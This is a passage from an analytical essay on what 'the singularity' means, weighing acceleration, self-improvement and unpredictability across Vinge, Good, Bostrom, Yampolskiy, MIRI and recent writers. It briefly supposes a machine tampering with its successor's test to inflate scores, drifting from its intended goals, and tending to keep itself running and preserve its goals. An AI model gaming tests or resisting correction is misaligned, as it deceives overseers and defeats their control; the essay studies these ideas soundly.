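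So a complete list of probabilities for a machine's next action can leave out what the machine is trying to do, which is the most important thing a person knows about it. Arbital uses "Vingean uncertainty" for the state of mind in which, as a machine becomes more intelligent, people become less sure of its exact actions but more sure of the outcome. The strong barrier claim moves from "people cannot know what a superhuman mind will do" to "people cannot know what will happen", and the chess example shows that this step is invalid.

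### What a forecaster has to know

Vinge once proposed a forecast of this kind himself. In his 1998 replies, he recalled that he or one of his characters had said that people after the singularity might be able to attain any goal they could state, if they could measure success objectively. He accepted that another commentator, Michael Nielsen, had found clear goals that would stay out of reach. A stated goal and an objective measure of success help make the result of a chess game predictable, but chess also has rules that the players can't change.

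A forecaster who knows a player's skill but not his goal can be badly wrong about the result. Suppose a chess grandmaster is rated 800 Elo points above a child. If he is certainly trying to win, the child's expected score is about 0.01. If there is a 10 per cent chance that he wants to let the child win, it rises to about 0.11. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty is then about his intentions, and replacing him with an even stronger player would hardly reduce it.

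A forecaster may also know a machine's goal in words without knowing what counts as achieving it. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can recognise checkmate, but if engineers build a machine to make people flourish, a forecaster needs to know how it measures flourishing. It might succeed by drugging people if it relies on how happy they say they are, or by banning mountain climbing if it relies on how long they live. A forecast that the machine will succeed would be correct in either case, but almost useless to someone who didn't know which measure it used.

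*Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) discusses why fixed rules matter for prediction. A novice can't imagine everything that a chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. A machine that plays tic-tac-toe perfectly can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy, provided that it stays within the game. Forecasts that depend on this assumption fail if the machine can turn some of its transistors into a radio, connect to the internet and offer a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. A forecast that the machine will achieve its goal may still hold, because having more options doesn't make it less likely to succeed.

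In an open world, people may not recognise a winning plan even when they see it. Yudkowsky imagines someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. This person could understand a scheme to run river water over the walls, but not a drawing of an air conditioner, because they wouldn't know the physics that makes it work.

Even when a machine's goal, the measure of success and the rules are all known, we can predict that it will succeed only if we know it is good enough. Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal in both matches against Kasparov, but it lost in 1996 and won in 1997. Chess players can judge each other's strength from past games, but the first superintelligence will have no record of performance at its own level.

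The forecast of a runaway only partly meets these conditions. If developers build machines to improve AI, they know what goal they intended, and they can measure success by testing each new machine. But the machines may have picked up a different goal, and they don't work under fixed rules. A machine that is supposed to raise its successor's test scores might do so by tampering with the test. Scores would then soar as predicted without the predicted rise in intelligence.

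### Bostrom's forecasts

Bostrom had already made several forecasts about a world with superintelligence in his 1998 comment on Vinge. He doubted that even extremely fast development and the arrival of superintelligence would make the future unpredictable. He also regretted that some people had made unpredictability part of the definition of the singularity, because he thought this created a mental block. He argued that if nobody could know anything about the world after the singularity, people couldn't anticipate what difference their actions would make, so they would have no reason to try to bring the singularity about in a desirable way.

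This is a reason not to live by the strong claim, but it doesn't refute it, because an unwelcome claim can still be true. It does show that anyone who tries to make superintelligence safer already relies on some knowledge of what lies beyond the prediction barrier.

Bostrom was fairly confident that a superintelligence would colonise space in a sphere expanding at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Physics sets the maximum speed, but the rest of the forecast assumes that the superintelligence wants more matter and energy, or something that requires them, and that nothing stops it. The forecast conflicts with Vinge's suggestion that people see no sign of aliens because advanced civilisations are too strange to interact with. A civilisation taking over whole galaxies would be hard to overlook, however strange it was. The apparently empty sky therefore fits Bostrom's forecast only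 if superintelligences are very rare or too far away for their effects to have reached us.

He also thought that if several independent superintelligences competed, economic reasoning would predict some of their behaviour, though he suspected that there might be only one. This reasoning doesn't require understanding their thoughts. If two competitors start with equal resources, and one's grow by 10 per cent a year and the other's by 9 per cent, the first will have about 96 times as much as the second after 500 years. A forecaster can expect most resources to end up with agents that invest well and waste little. But the forecast doesn't cover what those agents will do with them, and it fails if the leading agent decides to stop growing or if the others combine against it.

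Bostrom's most ambitious idea was the "track hypothesis". He argued that because people will create the first superintelligence, or become it, they should be able to influence its values. It will have the technology to make the world conform to those values, and it won't abandon them merely because it is intelligent. He thought a superintelligence could have the sole purpose of turning the universe into park benches, though he found it hard to see why anyone would build one. He concluded that the future has a limited number of "tracks", one for each set of values that influential people are likely to hold when the first superintelligence appears. Once events are on a track, they lead to the state of the world that best satisfies those values.

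This is the airport argument on the largest possible scale, and it depends on the same conditions. Bostrom allowed that the builders might give the superintelligence unintended values, but he treated this as a serious mistake that they could avoid. If such mistakes are likely, a forecaster can't learn the machine's values by studying its makers, and the list of possible tracks becomes much longer. Bostrom also said that knowing a superintelligence's values may not be enough to predict what the world will look like. Even if a forecaster knew that it would maximise pleasure, it might be very hard to work out which arrangement of matter contains the most pleasure, and impossible to imagine how that pleasure would feel. Bostrom agreed that posthumans could be as incomprehensible to people in this sense as people are to goldfish, but he thought people could still predict much of what posthumans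 would do.

### What Yampolskiy's proof covers

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, offers a proof that seems to rule out such forecasts. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could then make the same decisions, and so would be as intelligent as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so nobody can predict its decisions accurately.

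The result is narrow because Yampolskiy defines unpredictability as the inability to predict "precisely and consistently" which specific actions a system will take to reach its objectives, even for someone who knows its final goals. He says statistical forecasts can still do better than chance. He accepts that Deep Blue's developers could predict that the machine would try to win, and he includes Bostrom's forecasts in a review of what may be predictable. Bostrom never claimed to know a superintelligence's specific actions, so both men can be right.

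Large-scale forecasts can work even when detailed ones don't. Yampolskiy cites work by the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to simple rules. In some of these grids, the only known way to find out what every cell will do is to run the whole process. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that even some of these become predictable if you look at blocks of cells and ignore the small details.

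The proof also has a gap, because people can predict decisions that they couldn't have reached by themselves. If a superintelligence ran a railway and published an honest timetable, any passenger would know when the trains would leave. A passenger could even run a model railway by the same timetable without being as intelligent as the machine that worked it out. At most, the proof shows that people can't reproduce a superior machine's decisions by unaided reasoning, which is also the lesson of Deep Blue.

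Yampolskiy concludes that completely safe AI will always be impossible, but that safer AI is possible because people can make some predictions. The impossibility doesn't follow from the proof. Nobody can predict all of a chess program's moves, for example, but every legal move is harmless. Whether a superintelligence could be confined to harmless actions is a separate and much harder question.

### Do most goals call for the same means?

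Forecasters will often not know a superintelligence's goal, but many writers on AI think they can still predict some of its behaviour, because most goals share the same intermediate aims. Whatever its ultimate goal, a machine will probably find it useful to stay in operation, keep that goal, gain resources and become more capable. This thesis is usually called instrumental convergence. Arbital illustrates it with a huge alien machine whose purpose nobody knows. If people found superconducting cables inside, they could infer that the cables carried power efficiently from one part to another, because a designer with almost any purpose might need that.

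Suppose a machine has to choose between two doors. The first leads to one outcome, and the second leads to a room with nine more doors, each with a different outcome behind it. If the machine's ranking of the ten outcomes is random, its favourite is behind the second door nine times out of ten. A forecaster who knows nothing about the machine's goal can therefore predict its first choice with 90 per cent confidence, although she can't predict where it will end up.

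Good's argument shows that a machine could improve machines, but not that it would want to. Yampolskiy claims that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same intermediate aims, and that these reduce to a single drive to become the most intelligent agent possible. If he is right, that drive would supply the motive missing from Good's argument for a runaway.

Recent work in philosophy gives much weaker support. J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) used decision theory to study agents with randomly selected desires, and found that they would tend to preserve their desires, leave less to chance and keep more choices open for later, as in the example of the doors. It found no such tendency towards the other aims on the usual list, including self-improvement. Christian Tarsney's *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025) found some truth in the thesis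 that power is useful for most goals, but doubted that it predicts much, because a forecaster who doesn't know what an agent wants often can't say which of its options would give it more power. Tarsney thought the thesis more useful for predicting agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

That exception may well include a superintelligence. But developers don't choose goals at random, and a machine whose only goal is to bring someone a cup of coffee within five minutes has little reason to make itself more intelligent. The thesis makes it more likely that some machines would improve themselves if they could, though it doesn't justify Yampolskiy's claim about all of them. Some may be enough if a single machine can start the runaway.

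### The barrier inside the runaway

In a runaway, each machine that designs a more intelligent successor has to reason about a mind superior to its own, as people will when they build the first superhuman machine. Deep Blue's programmers dealt with a small version of this problem. Yudkowsky explains in *Vingean reflection* that they decided to run the program without knowing its moves because they had studied how it searched for moves and could see that its search was directed at winning.

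Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares examined the problem for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2015), a self-improving machine has to reason about its successors in general terms, because a machine that could foresee their every action would already be as intelligent as they are. The standard theory of rational choice doesn't allow for this, because it requires an agent to work out the possible consequences of each option, weight them by probability and choose the option with the best average. The machine can't evaluate a successor this way because it can't work through the successor's decisions in advance.

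Fallenstein and Soares therefore review research on machines that rely on formal proofs. Such a machine tries to prove something general about its successor rather than list what it will do. For example, it might try to prove that the successor will take an action only after proving that the action serves the original goal. This is difficult because, by a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a consistent system of mathematical proof cannot in general prove that whatever it proves is true. So a machine can't assume that what its successor proves is true just because the successor follows the same rules. MIRI presents proof as the best available model of abstract reasoning, but doubts that real machines would rely on it entirely.

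If the strong barrier applied to every mind thinking about a superior one, a machine would have no grounds for expecting its successor to share its goals. A machine that cared about those goals might then refuse to build a successor, in which case the barrier would prevent the explosion rather than just make it unpredictable. But a reckless machine would go ahead anyway, and so might a cautious one that feared falling behind its competitors. People already train AI systems without proof of how they will behave.

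Careful machines can produce a runaway only if a mind can know something important about a slightly superior one. In that case, people could also know something about the first superhuman machine, and could rely on it to reason about the next. The uncertainty would grow with each generation. If each machine improves on the last by 10 per cent, a hundredfold gain takes 49 generations. If each machine has a 99 per cent chance of passing on its goals intact, the goals have about a 61 per cent chance of surviving all 49 generations. With a 99.9 per cent chance at each step, they have about a 95 per cent chance. How far ahead people could predict a runaway would therefore depend largely on how reliably each machine can judge the next.

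## Attempts to assert all three claims at once

A theorist who asserts all three claims has to explain how they are connected, because claims that are plausible separately do not yet form a theory. Vinge's 1993 essay connects them causally.

### Vinge's causal chain

Put in order, Vinge's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Computer hardware keeps improving.
2. Better hardware allows people to create minds greater than human.
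3. Those minds speed up progress, including progress in creating still greater minds.
4. After that, the old models of the future are useless.

Kurzweil's sense of the word supplies step 1, Good's supplies much of step 3, and Vinge's own is step 4. Acceleration appears twice, as a cause of the first superhuman mind and as one of its effects. Vinge had decades of hardware data for the earlier acceleration and an analogy for the later one. Animals adapt mainly through natural selection, which has to try out every solution in the real world, while people can try out solutions in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected a comparable jump from machines that ran such simulations faster still.

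Hanson attacked this step on the Extropians' mailing list in September 1998. He pointed out that progress had sped up greatly over a hundred thousand years, although human brains had not become any faster. Computers had become vastly faster during the twentieth century, yet the rate of progress had hardly risen. Finney replied that computers might matter only once their total power rivalled that of all human brains, which was still some decades off. Hanson's examples show that processor speed alone doesn't determine the rate of progress, but they can't rule out Finney's threshold, because computers had not yet reached it.

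Each uncertain step also makes the whole chain less likely to be right. If each of the four steps had an 80 per cent chance of being right, given that the earlier ones were right, the chance that all four were right would be 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent.

The last step doesn't really depend on the third, though, because the goldfish argument applies however slowly the superhuman minds work. Vinge's argument is therefore better drawn as a fork, with superhuman minds leading to faster progress on one branch and to the failure of prediction on the other. Either inference could fail without weakening the other.

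The essay is inconsistent about which part of this structure is the singularity. Vinge calls superhumanity "the essence of the Singularity" when he distinguishes his idea from von Neumann's. A few pages later, he imagines a future in which hardware levels off and no machine ever wakes up, and he writes that this future lacks "the intellectual runaway that is the essence of the Singularity". If engineers built one superhuman machine and it never improved on itself, the singularity would have happened by the first description but not by the second.

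### What Vinge kept in 1998

When Bostrom separated Verticality, Superintelligence and Unpredictability, Vinge had to choose among them. He replied that Verticality was "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence, and that he believed in it mostly by analogy with past progress. He also admitted that the scenarios in his replies were inconsistent with one another. He offered only two statements as a fixed starting place, that superhuman intelligence was plausible and that it would make progress harder to understand. He had therefore kept superhuman intelligence and the line of argument that leads to the prediction barrier, but he now treated the runaway as optional, though in 1993 he had treated it as essential.

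Vinge no longer treated the runaway as part of the concept of the singularity, but he still expected it to happen. When he ranked the possibilities in mid-September, he put a very hard takeoff first, followed by a future in which people never learn to manage complex software and so no singularity occurs.

Hanson was really objecting to this reduction when he complained that little remained beyond the claim that big changes would follow superhuman minds. He noted that Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon such minds would come and how fast the changes would follow, but that these were not part of the concept and Vinge was unwilling to defend them. The complaint is fair as far as the debate goes, since economists could have tested the claims about speed more easily than the claim about understanding. But the reduction also made Vinge's position harder to refute. A critic who showed that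 superhuman machines would change the world slowly would have refuted the 1993 essay, but not the two statements of 1998.

### Definition or prediction?

If a geologist defines "the Big One" as an earthquake that destroys San Francisco, she can be wrong that it is coming, but not that it will destroy the city. If she defines it as an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more, she can be wrong about the destruction as well, because such an earthquake might leave most of the city standing.

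Bostrom asked whether the failure of one component would mean that there was no singularity or that Vinge had misdescribed it. The answer depends on whether that component is part of the definition of the singularity or a prediction about it. Suppose that in 2035 engineers build a machine more intelligent than any person, but it can't improve itself much, technology advances no faster than before, and forecasters predict as well as they ever did.

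| What defines the singularity | Has it happened? | What the theorist got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman intelligence (Vinge, 1993) | Yes | Its consequences |
| An intellectual runaway (also Vinge, 1993) | No | Whether superhuman intelligence brings a singularity |
| A point past which prediction is meaningless (Clemmensen, 1997) | No | The same |
| Change fast and deep enough to alter human existence irreversibly (Kurzweil, 2006) | No | Perhaps only the date |

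The people in the table could agree about what happened in 2035 and still differ over what counts as a mistake. If a component is a prediction, its failure refutes that prediction, but if it is part of the definition, its failure means only that the singularity has not happened yet, and a believer can go on waiting. Setting a date limits the wait. Vinge's window ends in 2030, so if the singularity had not happened by then, he would at least have had to explain why.

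Clemmensen's definition, which he took to be Vinge's, also makes the singularity relative to an observer at a particular moment, as Bostrom (1997) objected in a mailing-list post titled *Re: Black Goo*. Under this definition, even if change became immensely fast and computing power exploded, there would be no singularity for Bostrom if he found a way to predict something meaningful about the future of intelligence. He suggested calling Clemmensen's concept "the horizon" and keeping "singularity" for the explosive change, whether or not it was predictable.

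The definition of the singularity can also include Good's loop. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) described a machine that rewrites its own code. Past a "Transcend Point", each gain in intelligence makes the code efficient enough to produce another gain at least as large, or at least large enough to keep the process going. At the "Singularity Point", the machine can also obtain more computing power. He allowed that this process might eventually die out, but only at a level "unimaginably far above human intelligence". Anything less would be an "Inflexion Point". By this standard, a machine that became ten times as capable as the best scientists, cured most diseases and then stopped improving would not have brought about a singularity.

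All these definitions are legitimate, but switching between them in the middle of an argument can mislead readers. The hardware trend in Vinge's essay supports, at most, the arrival of superhuman minds. It does not directly support the essay's further prediction of "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". A reader who accepts the evidence for "the Singularity" in the thin sense may end up believing in the thick sense too.

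Vinge showed in 1998 how to avoid this by testing one component at a time. He imagined analysts in 2050 explaining why superhuman machines had never appeared. Their explanation was a law he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the greatest possible effectiveness of a software system rises only with the logarithm of its hardware's power. If so, a millionfold improvement in hardware would do only twice as much for software as a thousandfold one. Hardware could then follow Kurzweil's curve for decades while programs hardly got better.

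Vinge didn't claim that the law was true, but he said what evidence would bear on it. If people kept building large systems by deterministic software engineering, he would bet on the Counterpoint. If they turned to non-deterministic methods resembling biology, the singularity was probably on its way. Modern neural networks, which developers train rather than write rule by rule, fit the second description. By Vinge's test, then, the evidence has favoured the arrival of superhuman minds, but it gives little indication of whether they will improve themselves without limit or make prediction impossible.

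### Later definitions

Kurzweil's 2005 book contains all three ideas. It defines the Singularity as fast and far-reaching change, uses Good's loop of self-improving intelligence to help explain why change becomes so fast, and uses the event horizon to help explain the name. Since Kurzweil also makes forecasts beyond that horizon, he asserts the first two claims and treats the prediction barrier mainly as a metaphor.

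Broderick combined the ideas more tightly. In a passage from *The Spike*, reproduced in *Excerpts from The Spike*, he places the edge of the singularity where the future becomes opaque. A human-level machine takes charge of its own development, its speed and storage double "every eighteen months or much faster", and a superhuman machine follows very soon afterwards by historical standards. By adding "or much faster", Broderick obscures the choice between Kurzweil and Good. If each doubling takes 18 months, anyone can plot the machine's progress in advance on the familiar curve, but if each takes a week, the machine gains a thousandfold in ten weeks and that curve is useless.

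The futurist David Wood noticed a tension in his own composite definition. Its fourth element, in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, is inherent unpredictability, yet Wood also says that people have no time to lose because matters will probably be out of human hands once superintelligent AI has emerged. He replies that people can expect superintelligent beings to have ideas beyond human conception without knowing what those ideas will be, so uncertainty about what will happen is consistent with confidence that the changes will be profound. The reply is sound, but it works only for the mild version of the barrier, because the claim that matters will probably be out of human hands is a forecast about the world after superintelligence.

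Sandberg tried to separate the meanings instead. His overview from 2010 lists nine:

- accelerating change
- self-improving technology, where better tools speed up the making of better tools
- an intelligence explosion
- the emergence of superintelligence
- a prediction horizon
- a phase transition to new forms of organisation
- a complexity disaster, in which growing interconnection pays off but ends in a crisis
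- an inflexion point, after which progress slows
- infinite progress

He adds that a singularity may be local or global, and may unfold on the timescale of computers, hardware development, human life or history. Combining the nine meanings with these two scopes and four timescales would give 72 varieties, though some make little sense.

Sandberg accepts that some of the meanings may imply others, and he counts Vinge's 1993 essay among the texts that use several. He warns against merging elements that will probably occur together but don't have to. When all three meanings share one name, a curve that fits growth data well can seem to confirm the other two claims, which it doesn't test. Sandberg found many mathematical models of accelerating growth, a "notable lack" of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur, and few models of predictability. He wrote that historical growth data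 probably can't support or refute either of the last two ideas.

In the paper where he set out the steps from AI to AI++, Chalmers noted a loose sense of "singularity", in which ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences, and a very strict one, in which speed and intelligence become infinite. He took the core sense to be Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not it is fast or infinite, and used the word only for that. How fast an explosion would go and how much people could foresee then become separate questions. On this usage, Kurzweil's transformation of human life wouldn't count as a singularity unless a self-improvement loop produced it.

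Eden, Moor and colleagues, who edited the 2012 essay collection *Singularity Hypotheses*, sent their contributors fifteen questions, starting with what exactly the hypothesis claims and what could refute it. They found that writers disagreed about the singularity's causes, its timescale, and even whether it was an event or a period. Some expected artificial superintelligence and others enhanced people. These disagreements made the editors doubt that the notion was coherent.

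They also set out the "Argument from Acceleration". Technological progress has long been accelerating, and there are good reasons to expect this to continue for several more decades. If it does, technology will radically transform people's bodies, minds, societies and economies. Such a transformation is therefore likely. Neither its premises nor its conclusion concerns superhuman machines or the limits of prediction, so even if the argument succeeded, it would establish only the acceleration claim.

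The editors used two features, acceleration and discontinuity, to decide which essays belonged in the subject. "Discontinuity" here covers both a sudden turn in history, which might take hours or years, and a barrier to knowledge beyond which nobody can predict or understand events. Kurzweil, one of their main examples, expects a rupture in human history but insists that the growth curves will have no discontinuity, so whether he meets the editors' test depends on how the word is read. Thorstad's definition in *Against the singularity hypothesis* builds on theirs but avoids part of this problem by requiring the break to be in human history.

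Eden later added a third feature. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) concludes that all careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of this century share superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity. This list is close to Bostrom's from 1998 and also leaves out the self-improvement loop. It excludes any account in which technology stagnates for a long time before someone suddenly builds a self-improving machine.

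In *Past developments and present capabilities*, the first chapter of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gives up the word "singularity" and writes instead about an intelligence explosion and machine superintelligence. He says that the book is not about "the miscellaneous notions sometimes gathered under the rubric of 'the singularity'", explaining that people have used the term confusedly in many senses, that it has acquired an air of technological utopia, and that most of its meanings are irrelevant to his argument. A critic of the book therefore has to address a causal claim about machines, which flaws in Kurzweil's milestones would not refute.

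### The eight combinations

Each of the three claims can be true or false, which gives eight combinations. The table uses modest versions of the claims. The acceleration claim is true if a long trend of ever faster change continues until it transforms human life. The barrier claim is true if superhuman minds appear and cause existing forecasting methods to fail. The self-improvement claim is true if a feedback loop among machines raises intelligence far above the human level.

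| Acceleration | Barrier | Self-improvement | Scenario | Closest theorist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | Ever better computers lead to superhuman machines, which redesign themselves and leave forecasters helpless. | Vinge in 1993 |
| True | True | False | Fast progress in biology produces superhuman people. Nobody else can follow their science, but they can't raise their intelligence any further. | – |
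| True | False | True | Machines improve themselves along a smooth curve, and forecasters go on using it. | Kurzweil |
| True | False | False | Cheap machines take over human work and the economy doubles within months, but no runaway occurs and economics still applies. | Hanson |
| False | True | True | After a century of stagnation, a machine in one laboratory starts to improve itself, and its inventions follow no known pattern. | – |
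| False | True | False | Technology creeps forward. A few superhuman minds appear, stay as they are and make slow discoveries that nobody can follow. | – |
| False | False | True | After a century of stagnation, a machine improves itself and brings about the outcome that people had warned of. | Yudkowsky and Soares |
| False | False | False | Progress levels off before anyone builds a superhuman mind. | Modis |

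The last column is approximate. Yudkowsky and Soares, for instance, don't deny that technology has accelerated, but their warning doesn't need it to.

All eight rows describe possible courses of events, so none of the modest claims implies another, and no two exclude each other. Some rows become impossible when the strong versions replace the modest ones.

The table also shows how much Vinge gave up in 1998. His 1993 essay is right only in the first row, while his two later statements are right in all four rows where the barrier is true, because they require neither a long acceleration nor a runaway.

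### How probable is the conjunction?

Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives the acceleration claim a probability of 0.8, the self-improvement claim 0.5 and the barrier claim 0.4. The probability that all three are true could then be anything from 0 to 0.4.

To see why, imagine ten equally likely futures. Acceleration holds in eight of them, self-improvement in five and the barrier in four. The claims therefore fail two, five and six times, or 13 times in total, so every future could contain at least one failure and the three claims would never be true together. At the other extreme, the four futures with a barrier could all be among the five with self-improvement, and those five among the eight with acceleration, so all three claims would be true in four of the ten futures.

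If the claims are independent, the probabilities multiply:

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.16

Causal links like Vinge's can raise this figure. The general rule is

P(A and S and B) = P(A) × P(S given A) × P(B given A and S)

where A is acceleration, S is self-improvement and B is the barrier. Suppose that accelerating technology makes a self-improvement loop more likely, so that S has a probability of 0.6 if A is true. Suppose also that superhuman minds produced by such a loop would probably defeat forecasters, so that B has a probability of 0.7 if A and S are both true. The conjunction then has a probability of 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 0.34. This is twice the figure for independent claims, although each claim on its own is exactly as probable as before.

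The same links make the theory more fragile. If S has a probability of 0.5 overall and 0.6 when A is true, its probability is only 0.1 when A is false. Anyone who used these links to defend all three claims together would therefore have to treat a long technological stagnation as strong evidence against an intelligence explosion, while someone who thought the claims were independent would not.

The claims can also make one another less likely. If Kurzweil's curve stayed accurate after machines took over research, at least one forecasting method would still work, which makes the barrier less likely. If B had a probability of only 0.2 when A and S are both true, the probability of all three would fall to about 0.1.

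Vinge's retreat therefore looks sensible. With the figures above, his two statements of 1998 have a probability of 0.4, because together they amount to the barrier claim as the table defines it. The probability that all the 1993 claims are true cannot exceed 0.4, and it is much lower unless the claims are strongly linked.

### The word in 2025 and 2026

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published the essay "The Gentle Singularity" on his blog in June 2025. It begins "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", which sounds like Vinge and Good together. Most of what follows is closer to Kurzweil. Altman writes that exponential progress always looks vertical when we look ahead and flat when we look back, but is "one smooth curve", and that the singularity happens bit by bit.

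He is more cautious about self-improvement. He says AI was already helping researchers build better AI and calls this a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", but grants that it differs from a system rewriting its own code without human help. He adds that if researchers could do ten years' work in one year, or in one month, the rate of progress would obviously be quite different. Such a change fits awkwardly with a single smooth curve, unless it is already built into the curve.

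Altman doesn't assert the prediction barrier, although he uses the term "event horizon". He expected systems that could find new insights to arrive in 2026 and thought robots that could do real-world tasks might arrive in 2027. He also predicted that people would still love their families and swim in lakes in the 2030s. Eden and colleagues explain that an event horizon is both a limit on what outsiders can observe and a point of no return. Altman needs only the point of no return, so his essay belongs in the third row of the table, with Kurzweil.

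Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) belongs in the same category. It argues that AI able to replace human researchers would produce a century of technological progress in a decade. According to Forethought's shorter version, the amount of cognitive work that AI models can do was growing more than twentyfold a year. It adds that even at half that rate, AI's cognitive work could overtake that of all human researchers and then grow another millionfold within a decade. The arithmetic is correct if "half" refers to the exponential rate, because growth of √20, or about 4.5 times a year, reaches a millionfold in a little over nine years.

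Forethought also recommends that people start designing institutions for this period, including rights for digital beings and rules about property in space. These plans assume some knowledge of the world after superintelligence but allow for many surprises, so they conflict with the strong version of the prediction barrier but not the mild one.

Forethought's choice of title reflects a wider change in vocabulary. AISafety.info, a website that explains AI safety to newcomers, notes that writers have used "singularity" inconsistently and that the AI alignment community no longer uses it much. Its article attributes the inconsistency to how much writers emphasize accelerating progress, self-improvement and unknowability, the same three ideas that Bostrom and Yudkowsky were trying to separate.

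The composite definition still appears in reference works. In March 2026, Wikipedia's article *Technological singularity* stated that Good, Vinge and Kurzweil define the concept in terms of the creation of superintelligence, and argue that predicting human life after it is "difficult or impossible". This describes Vinge fairly well but fits Good and Kurzweil badly, because both made forecasts about life with superhuman machines. The phrase "difficult or impossible" also combines the mild and strong versions of the prediction barrier, though the difference between them determines whether anyone can plan for superintelligence.

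Other statements from 2026 are weaker. On his home page, Bostrom remarked that so much was happening in AI that keeping up "risks becoming a full-time occupation". This describes the pace of events without committing him to a growth curve or a runaway. Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence within a year is closer to Good's position, but it holds only if the acceleration compounds, so she doesn't assert that a runaway will happen.
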